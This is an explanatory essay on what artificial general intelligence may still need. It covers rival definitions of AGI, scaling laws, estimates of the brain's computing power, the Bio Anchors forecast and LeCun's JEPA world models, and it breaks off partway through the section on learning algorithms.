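# Computing Power, Algorithms and Bodies: What Artificial General Intelligence May Still Need

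## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that would match people across the full range of mental tasks. Some definitions add physical tasks. The word "general" distinguishes AGI from earlier AI programs that each did one job, such as playing chess or reading postal addresses. Researchers disagree about whether present methods will lead to AGI and, if not, what is missing. Some think these methods are enough but need far more computing power than anyone has yet given them. Others think more computing power would not be enough because today's systems need too much data and stop learning once in use, so AGI requires better learning algorithms. Others hold that intelligence needs a body, since a system that has never acted in the world cannot properly understand it. Still others think no ingredient is missing and the remaining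 work is engineering, which means building a system that can learn, training it in rich surroundings and keeping the versions that do best.

Members of these camps can agree on every fact about today's systems and still reach opposite conclusions, because they mean different things by AGI. In July 2026 Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher at New York University, wrote on X that AI systems had passed a common-sense notion of AGI, at least for problems that a person can solve on paper. Yann LeCun (2026), a pioneer of neural networks and Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, replied on 4 July that no car drives itself at level 5, the industry's term for driving anywhere, in any conditions, without human help, and that no car learns to drive in a few hours of practice, as a teenager does. He also wrote that no household robot can do what a ten-year-old can do the first time they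 are asked, and that no robot is nearly as smart as a house cat.

Only the last line of the reply, "The G in AGI is nonsense", contradicts Wilson, who had limited his claim to work on paper. LeCun's list also mixes two complaints. Driving and housework are physical, so they concern the range of tasks, while the teenager's few hours of practice concern the speed of learning. If a company built a car that could drive anywhere after training on billions of hours of recordings, LeCun could still object that it had learned too slowly.

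LeCun made the same argument in November about a much bigger feat. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproved for more than 150 years, and said he had developed it with the company's Claude model. Elon Musk took this as a sign that superintelligence had arrived. According to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), LeCun replied that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, while car makers have billions of hours of data and still no level-5 car. NDTV treated the proof as settled. Eisenstadt and Metz, in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* (2026), wrote that it still lacked independent verification, though Andrew Sutherland of MIT told them he had checked it on his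 own computer and had seen checks by at least three other mathematicians. If the proof is correct, it strengthens Wilson's claim about paper but doesn't affect LeCun's claim about cars.

### Three definitions of AGI

Loose definitions of AGI lead to loose verdicts on how close it is. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* compares two such verdicts. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he was "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI, which he took to mean AI that can do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said AGI had already arrived, but he would have counted an AI agent that builds a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He gave 100,000 such agents a 0% chance of building Nvidia. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) conclude from such differences that the term has no precise meaning and that people mostly define it to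 suit their own business. They quote OpenAI's charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Their complaint is fair against much of what executives say, but less so against definitions that specify what would count as failure.

The most detailed of these is in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines an AGI as a system that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the breadth of its mental abilities and its skill at each. Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built up over a century by looking at which mental tests the same people tend to do well on. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, and a system needs all 100 to count as AGI. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

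| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on novel problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The unevenness of the scores matters more than the total. GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories, and under this definition no improvement in mathematics could make up for that zero. Both models are older than the ones people were arguing about in the second half of 2026, so their scores are little guide to what the most advanced models can do now.

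Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out motor skills and touch to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and motors. The psychological theory did not require this. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces a standard list of 16 broad human abilities from the same tradition, which includes tactile, kinesthetic and psychomotor abilities. A different selection from that list would have given a partly physical definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out a second gap in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which does not specify whether a system can pass by only answering prompts or must also pursue goals unprompted.

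Tim Dettmers (2025), in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, draws the line elsewhere. Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, complains that people in the San Francisco Bay Area who predict AGI within a few years leave physical tasks out of it. A system that can do everything humans do would have to do physical work as well, he argues, and he describes such work as the largest sector of the economy. On this definition a machine that proved every open conjecture in mathematics would fall short until it, or robots under its control, could also do economically useful work in the physical world. Dettmers expects that never to happen, partly because of what he takes to be the limits of computer hardware. (He disclosed a month later that an AI model had produced more than 95% of the essay's text, working from what he had dictated. That is an odd companion to the thesis, though no argument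 against it.)

A cognitive and a physical definition may differ less than they appear to. *The AI industrial explosion part 5*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a purely cognitive AGI could drive cars, fly aircraft and perform surgery from another room, as people do, if someone gave it suitable machines to control. This seems right, and it implies that when an AI fails with good machinery, the failure is evidence about its mind. A self-driving car already has wheels, brakes and cameras, and a person sitting in it can drive it, so it is hard to attribute the failure in LeCun's example to a shortage of hardware. His household robots are a weaker example, since their hands are much worse than a child's.

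François Chollet, the AI researcher who designed the ARC series of puzzle tests, set out a third kind of definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, given what it started with, how much experience it has had, and how far the new tasks differ from the old. If two drivers are equally skilled, but one practised for 20 hours and the other for a billion, the first is far more intelligent by this definition. A system could in principle reach human level on a long list of skills and still do poorly by this measure if it had needed a huge amount of separate training for each.

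The definition also helps with a reader's reply to LeCun, quoted by NDTV, that the 17-year-old "had 17 years of training". Anyone who compares learning speeds has to decide how to count those years of walking, looking and being a passenger, as well as whatever evolution built in beforehand, and these decisions make an enormous difference to the comparison.

LeCun would drop the word "general". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*, he and his co-authors argue that evolution made human intelligence highly specialised and that people cannot see their own blind spots. They write that Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. They would judge a system by how fast it adapts to new tasks, which is close to Chollet's view. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had already objected that such arguments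 confuse general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis has the stronger argument about the word, since a machine could be as general as a person without solving every conceivable problem, but the case for measuring adaptability does not depend on the word. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reach a similar conclusion from the history of the term in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply to a 2026 essay in *Nature* which claimed that AGI had arrived. They cite Legg and Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments, and argue that high marks on a fixed set of tests never met that standard.

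### How developers make a large language model

Most of the argument concerns large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights.

Developers begin by training the network to predict text. They split an enormous amount of writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give the network a passage with the next token hidden. The network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability it assigned to the true token, so the penalty is about 0.7 when p is one half and about 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. The training program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The network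 learns a good deal of grammar and geography without anyone entering them by hand, because they help with prediction.

After this stage, a network can continue text but does not reliably answer questions or carry out tasks. Developers usually show it examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and the training program changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from a model of what human raters prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether a computer program passes its tests. A training environment is the setting, usually software, in which the model acts and receives its score.

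Developers normally freeze a model's weights after training. The model can still use whatever a person puts into the conversation, and it can pick up a new rule from a few examples there, but the network is unchanged when the conversation ends. Many products work around this by saving notes outside the network for the model to read later, which does not change what the network has learned. These systems lack continual learning, meaning learning that goes on during use and lasts without erasing older knowledge. This largely explains the zeros for memory storage in the table.

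Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a system. Researchers count it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and write FLOP/s for the number of operations per second. A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes six FLOP per weight per token of text. By this rule, a model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Running without pause, one chip that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would need about 190 years to do this, and ten thousand such chips would need about a week.

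The argument about bodies uses two terms, embodiment and grounding. Embodiment means having effectors (such as hands, wheels or a voice) to act on the surroundings and sensors to detect the results. A character in a simulated world has virtual embodiment, while "embodiment" alone refers to a physical body. Grounding is the connection between a symbol and the thing it stands for. A child connects the word "lemon" with a colour, a weight in the hand and a sour taste, whereas a network trained only on text connects it with other words. Researchers have long disagreed about whether connecting words only with other words can amount to understanding.

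### Four things "barrier" can mean

People on all sides speak of barriers to AGI, and the word covers obstacles of very different weight.

The strongest claim is that AGI is impossible in principle, which takes a mathematical proof or a law of physics to establish. Such results exist, but it matters exactly what they rule out. The Decoder reports that LeCun and his co-authors object to definitions of AGI as truly general by citing the No Free Lunch theorem, under which no single algorithm can do best on all possible problems. The theorem is sound, but it doesn't rule out a machine that does as well as people on the problems people face, since human brains are subject to the same theorem.

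An obstacle can also be financial. Much of Dettmers's argument concerns cost, although his title sounds like a proof of impossibility. He writes that steady gains need exponentially growing resources. Suppose each equal step in ability costs ten times as much as the one before. The sixth step then costs 100,000 times as much as the first, and development stops when nobody will pay, even though no law forbids going on. Better methods or cheaper chips would move this limit, so Dettmers also has to argue that neither methods nor chips will improve much.

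*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists six problems that researchers are working on and have not solved: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. The list is reasonable, but the post also claims that language models have made no progress on any of the six. That is a much stronger claim, because a problem can remain unsolved even while researchers make fast progress on it. The scores from Hendrycks and colleagues support the claim for continual learning, where GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score zero. They count against it for planning and generalization, because the score on the reasoning tests, which cover planning and the discovery of unstated rules, rose from 0 to 7 out of 10 in about two years.

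Finally, a problem may stay open because hardly anyone is working on it. Dettmers gives the example of stitching sleeves to a T-shirt, which he calls unsolved for robots and mostly not worth the money to solve. If he is right about the money, a lack of progress there would reveal little about how hard the task is. LeCun and his co-authors similarly argue that the whole field's concentration on one family of language models slows progress. They would rather see work on world models, which are internal models that predict how a situation will change, including in response to a system's own actions. LeCun left Meta in 2025 and, as Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* (2026) reports, founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs to pursue that approach, so people are now working on this idea full time.

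## The case that general intelligence needs more computing power

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought AI remained unsolved because researchers could not afford the computers it needed. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) reports that AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second) from 1960 to 1990. Computers became far cheaper over those thirty years, but research budgets shrank about as fast, from $10 million machines in the 1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. Moravec put 1 MIPS at the level of an insect's brain. If he was right, decades of disappointing results were weak evidence against the methods, because hardly anyone had run them on a machine more powerful than an insect's brain.

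### Raw power and the bitter lesson

Moravec first made this argument as a graduate student, in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976). Evolution had produced clever animals along several separate lines, including octopuses, crows and whales, so he suspected that intelligence was easier to build than people assumed. He thought AI lacked speed. He estimated that the human visual system performs about 10,000 simple operations a second, each over a whole image of a million points, while his laboratory's PDP-10 computer took 160 seconds to perform one, making it 1.6 million times too slow. He compared this to early aviation, when weak engines made flight very difficult. Given enough power, he wrote, a shingle will fly, and engineers can work on the aerodynamics afterwards.

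Moravec's adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, disagreed. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy wrote that the ideas of the time might not reach human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power, and that existing computers might reach it if programmed well enough. Using Moravec's figures, he calculated that a PDP-10 could run the brute-force method on a single picture in 160,000 seconds, a little under two days. If speed were the only obstacle, anyone could test the method by running it for that long and checking whether theEXISTING computer had seen what a person sees. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time.

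This is a good objection, since a shortage of power ought to make a machine slow rather than stupid, but it assumes that the programmer already has the right program. A program that had to learn from a million pictures, at two days each, would need about 5,000 years. Moravec argued in part that researchers with more power could try rival schemes and see which worked, and the later history of AI has mostly supported him on that point.

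In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made a similar claim about the whole field. He argues that researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helps at first, but progress levels off and a general method that uses far more computation eventually overtakes them. In chess, deep search beat programs full of human chess knowledge. The same happened in Go twenty years later, once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton attributes this pattern to researchers' short time horizons. During a single project, the available computing power looks fixed, so adding human knowledge seems the only way to improve a program, but over a slightly longer period computing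 becomes far cheaper.

Sutton recommends methods that keep improving as computation grows. He does not claim that more compute is all AI needs, though people often cite his essay as if he did. He names search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving without limit, and leaves open whether anyone has found the right version of either. Even in chess, Moravec credits a handful of good ideas as well as a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences that machines could examine. Sutton's examples are also all successes, and he does not count the general methods that used a lot of computation and failed. His essay is therefore better evidence that general methods overtake hand-built knowledge than that any particular general method will succeed.

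### What scaling laws predict

In 2020 a group based mainly at OpenAI put numbers on the idea. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text. They measured each model's loss, which is the penalty −log p averaged over text the model had not seen. The loss fell smoothly as they added weights, text or compute, provided that the other two were not holding the model back. Researchers call a fitted formula of this kind a scaling law. For compute spent in the most efficient way, the law was

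L ∝ C^(−0.05)

where L is the loss and C is the training compute. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Take a model with a loss of 3.0, which corresponds to giving the true next token a typical probability of 5%. After the tenfold increase its loss is 2.67 and the probability is nearly 7%. To halve the loss takes 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times.

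Optimists and pessimists can both use this result. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend weakening at the top of the range they tested, and details such as the depth of the network hardly mattered, so a company could buy a predictable improvement without waiting for a new idea. But each further improvement of the same size multiplies the cost, as Dettmers complains.

Their advice on how to spend the money did not last. They recommended putting most of any new compute into a larger network, so that a tenfold budget would buy a network about 5.4 times as large and only 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind tested this with more than 400 models in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that developers should increase the two at the same rate. They fitted this formula:

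L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The researchers estimate the constants A, B, α and β from the trained models. The exponents α and β set how quickly the loss falls with more weights or more text. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) explains the three terms: E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, A/N^α is the error from using a network of limited size, and B/D^β is the error from training it on a limited sample of text. E remains because nobody can fully predict text. For example, many words could follow "they named the baby".

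*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the fitted values as A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. These values can be used to compare two DeepMind models trained with the same compute. The earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion weights. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and was trained on four times as much text, about 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives Gopher a size error of 0.05 and a data error of 0.24, and Chinchilla 0.08 and 0.16. Chinchilla's size error is 0.03 higher, but its data error is 0.08 lower, so the formula predicts that it should perform better. Chinchilla did beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

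According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Kaplan and colleagues went wrong because they extrapolated from early training, which made large networks with little training look better than they were. Correcting this error showed that developers had been wasting compute, and it produced one of the biggest gains from compute in these years. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the correction was equivalent to having 1.75 to 4 times as much compute, with the larger saving for larger models.

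Later work has adjusted the Chinchilla result too. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives a formula in which the best number of tokens per weight stays constant only if α and β are equal. With the published values, it would rise by about 25% for every tenfold increase in compute. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reconstructed part of the original data and fitted the formula again. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) cites the result as an equal split between size and data, within statistical error. Developers now often train small networks on far more text than the optimum of about 20 tokens per weight, because small networks are cheaper to run once customers start using them.

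The floor, E, matters more for this argument. Kaplan and colleagues' simple law has no such term, though they did say that the loss must flatten out before it reaches zero. In Hoffmann's version, ten times Chinchilla's compute removes about 29% of the avoidable error and leaves E unchanged. Neither law includes a measure of ability. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) warns that loss can be an imperfect proxy for performance on language tasks, and nobody knows what value of L, if any, would amount to general intelligence. The laws therefore support the claim that more compute lowers the loss, but an estimate of how much compute would produce AGI has to come from elsewhere.

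### How much computing the brain does

The brain is the obvious place to look for an estimate of how much computing power general intelligence needs. Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), consulted more than 30 experts for *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020). The report estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any mental task a brain can do, not the minimum required. Carlsmith compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge before building a new one nearby. That many bricks will be enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

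Carlsmith used four methods, one of them in two versions.

| Method | How it reaches a number | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Count the signals between brain cells and the arithmetic needed to imitate them | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Functional (retina) | Scale up from programs that imitate the retina | 10¹² to 10²⁰ |
| Functional (visual cortex) | Scale up from a network that recognises images | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
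| Limit | Work out what an ideal computer could do on the brain's 20 watts | at most about 7 × 10²¹ |
| Communication | Compare signal traffic in the brain with traffic in computers | 10¹⁴ or less, up to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith trusted the mechanistic method most. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions through which neurons pass signals, and he thinks a neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. This gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals through synapses every second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 FLOP to imitate the effect of each signal, it needs 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in total. Carlsmith argues that this range probably also covers learning, and that the brain's other chemical and electrical signals add little because they are slower, rarer or less precise. Some researchers would put the figure far higher. One neural-network model of a single neuron takes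 so much computation that simulating a whole brain this way might need 10²¹ FLOP/s.

The functional method starts from a part of the brain that computers can already imitate to some degree. An image-recognition network that processes ten pictures a second uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith's middle case assumes that image recognition takes up 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the whole brain, and that matching human performance would take 100 times the network's compute. These assumptions give an estimate of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain, though Carlsmith calls the percentages "very made-up".

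The limit method uses Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, to calculate the most that a computer working in the usual way could do on the brain's energy. The brain may not work that way, so this is not a strict upper limit. The communication figures are other people's rough estimates, which Carlsmith did not check.

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. Both estimates assume the right software. The report acknowledges that the experts consulted may have leaned towards low numbers, and that arithmetic is often not the bottleneck. For example, Eugene Izhikevich did not have enough memory to store the connections in his large brain simulation, so his program had to regenerate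 them at every step.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, had reached a similar answer decades earlier. He estimated that a computer needs 1,000 MIPS to do the retina's work, then multiplied by 100,000 because the brain is that much larger, which gave 10¹⁴ instructions a second. He expected cheap machines to reach this in the 2020s. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls thinking in 1974 that 10¹² would be enough and that a crash programme could supply it in ten years. By Carlsmith's figures, a $10,000 chip could perform up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 2020. If an instruction and a FLOP are roughly comparable, Moravec's 1998 hardware forecast was about right, but humanlike robots did not arrive when the hardware did.

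### From a brain to a training run

The most natural explanation is that Moravec had estimated the computing power needed to run a mind, and creating one takes much more. He partly foresaw this, expecting that factory supercomputers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's computer, would do the training and that manufacturers would then copy the results into each robot. But the gap between training and use can be far larger than that. Carlsmith gives the example of an image network that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train.

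Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, centred her 2020 forecast, usually called Bio Anchors, on training. A biological anchor is an estimate of the compute AGI needs, based on something in nature. The simplest is the lifetime anchor. A person of about 32 has been alive for 10⁹ seconds, so at Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain does 10²⁴ FLOP in becoming a capable adult. If a machine could learn as efficiently as a child does, that much training compute would be enough.

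AI companies passed this figure some time ago. OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Published estimates for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, are about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 lifetimes. These estimates are above even the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range for the brain, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which gives lifetimes of 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP.

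A lifetime's compute is no longer expensive either. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would take 10⁹ seconds to do it, as long as the person takes, but 32 such chips would take a year. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, the computation costs about $560,000 at full speed, or $1.4 million at 40% of full speed, which is closer to what happens in practice. At the 2020 price that Carlsmith quotes, doing the same work in a year would have taken about 320 chips costing $3.2 million. A university laboratory with a decent grant could now afford the compute of a human upbringing, but it wouldn't know how to use it to produce general intelligence.

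Cotra's neural-network anchors do not assume that a machine learns like a child. She started with a model about as large as the brain, which she put at roughly 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. She then estimated how many attempts at a task such a model would need, based on the pattern in existing networks that larger models need more training. She multiplied this by the length of an attempt, because a model that learns whether it did well only at the end of a long project has to run for the whole project each time. Cotra considered lengths from seconds to years, and a year contains more than 30 million seconds, so this choice alone can change the answer by seven orders of magnitude. *Hans Moravec*, a wiki page drawn from the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives her overall training figure as around 10³³ FLOP.

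A machine running at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would need about three billion years to get through that. This anchor assumes a brain ten times as large as the lifetime anchor does, and training that lasts a hundred million times as long. Almost all of the difference between the two anchors therefore comes from a guess about how much worse than a person the machine is at learning.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, used the biological anchors to judge when it would be surprising for AI not to have arrived. He never thought it would arrive in the way these calculations describe. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he says that compute is probably not the only obstacle, and that it may prove prohibitively hard to give AI enough practice at the tasks that matter. But on Cotra's projections, companies would be able to afford absurdly large training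 runs by 2060, and researchers would have had forty years to clear the other obstacles. He gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by then, meaning AI that can automate enough science and technology to transform the world, and at least a 10% chance by 2036.

### How the forecast fared

Cotra combined her anchors into a weighted average, projected the growth of compute, and got a median date in the early 2050s. By 2022 she had moved her own estimate to 2040. In February 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and found most of its parts accurate. Progress since 2020 had come largely from compute, and Cotra had been close on how much companies would spend and how fast chips would get cheaper.

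The worst error was in algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lets a developer reach the same result with less compute. Cotra assumed about 30% a year. The later estimate that Alexander uses is 200%, or a tripling each year. She based her figure mainly on one study of image-recognition networks, then lowered it, and warned readers that she had spent less time on this than on any other major part of the model. Because of this error and her omission of longer training runs, the forecast implied that effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, the forecast rate multiplies effective compute by about 600 and the actual rate by about 140,000. In 2025, John Crox put the newer numbers into an updated version of the model, which then forecast AGI in 2030.

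Alexander says this matches current opinion, but he is comparing a forecast with newer forecasts, since there is no agreement that AGI has arrived. The growth rates are measurements, or at least estimates based on measurements. The amount of compute needed for AGI is still a guess, and correcting the growth rates does not test it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, had attacked that guess when the forecast was new. As *Hans Moravec* reports his argument, the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that an AGI must also run on 20 watts, or that it will appear once technology can supply a computer with that much power. A machine built on different principles will use different amounts of everything, so it is odd to single out computation as the quantity that must match the brain's. This seems right as an objection to a predicted date, since the brain's computing power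 does not show when a differently built machine will work. It has less force against Carlsmith's more modest claim that a certain amount of computing power would be enough with the right software, because the existence of brains is decent evidence for that.

Yudkowsky also expected a change of method to make the calculation obsolete, and people disagree about whether this has happened. Alexander sees only one relevant break since 2020, around 2024, when developers began to gain a lot from test-time compute, the calculation a trained model does before it answers. He thinks this was too small to be the kind of shift Yudkowsky meant. Critics of the review think it was that kind of shift, because it improved the models without the usual hundredfold increase in training compute, the quantity Cotra was tracking. In Cotra's defence, running a model for longer soon becomes expensive, and past some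 point it costs less to hire a person.

The critics have a stronger case against the averaging. Alexander observes that the most extreme anchors cancel, leaving the average close to the most plausible single anchor, a brain-sized model with tasks lasting hours to days, though he allows that this may have been luck. Averaging helps when several methods measure the same thing with independent errors. If five factors in a product are each off by about a factor of two, the errors partly cancel, and the result is typically off by less than a factor of five. But if one of the factors has no real connection with the answer, there is no limit to how wrong the product can be, and averaging it with another irrelevant number does not help. The anchor based on all the computation in evolution may be irrelevant in this way, since most of that computation took place in nematode worms.

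### After the lifetime figure

Anyone who thinks compute is the missing ingredient now has to explain why Grok 4, trained with 500 times the computation estimated for a human brain over a lifetime, is not agreed to be AGI. One possible explanation is that the estimate for the brain is too low. At 10²¹ FLOP/s, a lifetime comes to 10³⁰ FLOP, which is 2,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4. But Carlsmith gave less than a 10% chance to any figure above 10²¹ FLOP/s, and raising the estimate only after the lower one had been passed would be suspect.

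The better reply is that present networks learn much less efficiently than brains, as the neural-network anchors assumed, so general intelligence needs more compute than the lifetime figure. If methods improved threefold a year for five years, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP at 2020 levels of efficiency, still some 8,000 times short of 10³³. Growth of 10.7-fold a year would close that gap in about four years, if chips, power and data allow it, so the compute position remains plausible and makes a fairly near-term prediction.

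The lifetime anchor survives, but it loses much of its appeal. It was attractive because it came from a working example, the brain, and needed no guess about how well machines learn. Once its defenders multiply it by an allowance for poor learning, the estimate depends mostly on that allowance, and a large enough one can explain away any failure. Even an allowance of a thousand would put the target at 10²⁷, just above the computing power used to train Grok 4.

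People who think general intelligence needs better algorithms object to using more computing power to make up for inefficient learning. For many abilities, the dispute is only over whether companies will buy enough chips to make up for the inefficiency before someone finds an algorithm that learns more from less. But some abilities may not come from more computing power at any scale. For example, a network whose weights are fixed after training doesn't retain what it learns in a conversation, even with a thousand times the computing power.

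## The case that better learning algorithms are missing

People who think AGI needs better learning algorithms disagree about what is wrong with the current ones. Yann LeCun thinks developers train networks to predict the wrong thing. Under François Chollet's definition of intelligence, a system is less intelligent if it needs a huge amount of practice to learn each new skill. Rich Sutton and Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, object that a model trained to imitate people can't keep learning once its developers freeze it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants to add explicit symbols and rules to the network. Fixing one of these faults might not fix the others.

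### Predicting in an abstract space

In *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) asked why AI handles video and other sensor data so badly. He blames the method of predicting the next word. According to The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, he told an audience in Seoul in October that this method works well for code and mathematics because they are predictable sequences, but that most of what happens in the real world is much less predictable.

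Predicting text is manageable because tokens come from a fixed list, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. If a network has to output the next frame of a windy street and is trained to minimize its average error on each pixel, its best answer is a blur of all the ways the leaves might move. Video generators that sample one possible future at a time avoid the blur, but they still use computation to predict the leaves, which don't matter to a driver. *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026), from LeCun's company AMI Labs, makes the stronger claim that generative approaches do not work well on unpredictable sensor data, and says the company's own models will ignore the unpredictable details.

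LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts a summary of the next frame and never the frame itself. Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*, describe a version for systems that act. One network, the encoder, turns each camera image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Another, the predictor, takes the current embedding and an action and guesses the next embedding. The training program then encodes the image that actually came next and measures how far off the guess was:

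loss = ‖F(zₜ, aₜ) − zₜ₊₁‖²

Here zₜ is the embedding at time t, aₜ is the action and F is the predictor. Training adjusts both the encoder and the predictor to reduce this loss, so the encoder tends to discard information that F can't predict.

If the encoder turned every image into the same list of zeros, the predictor would always be right but the embeddings would be useless, a failure researchers call collapse. Zhang and colleagues prevent it with an extra penalty that keeps the embeddings of different images spread out in a bell curve of the same width in every direction.

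To plan, the system encodes the current image and an image of the goal. It searches for the sequence of actions whose predicted final embedding is closest to the goal's, carries out the first few actions, encodes a new image and repeats the search.

Zhang and colleagues stack several JEPAs, each predicting twice as far ahead as the one below. The top level makes a coarse plan, and the first state it predicts becomes the target for the level below. The bottom level works out the actual movements. In one of their test worlds, an agent moves through four rooms while a distracting dot drifts and sometimes jumps to a random place. The agent's position remained easy to recover from the embeddings at every level, but the dot's position became harder to recover at higher levels, where a forecast is more likely to span a jump. The system learned the filtering LeCun wants without being told which object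 mattered.

In a simulated maze with a four-legged walker, three levels raised the success rate from 18% to 73% and used less computation for planning. The gain seems to depend on both dividing up time and giving each level its own kind of embedding. When all the levels shared one kind, the success rate was little more than half that of the full system. A single-level plan judged by the most abstract embedding, without dividing up time, succeeded only 22% of the time. Adding a fourth level lowered the success rate to 63%. Three levels also did badly at pushing a block around, probably because the training recordings were too short. In the manipulation tasks, the higher levels filtered out very little.

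The search also takes a lot of computation. According to *WARP-JEPA* (2026), a follow-up, each level starts with 25 to 800 candidate action sequences and improves them over 30 to 90 rounds. The system then acts for ten steps and repeats the search.

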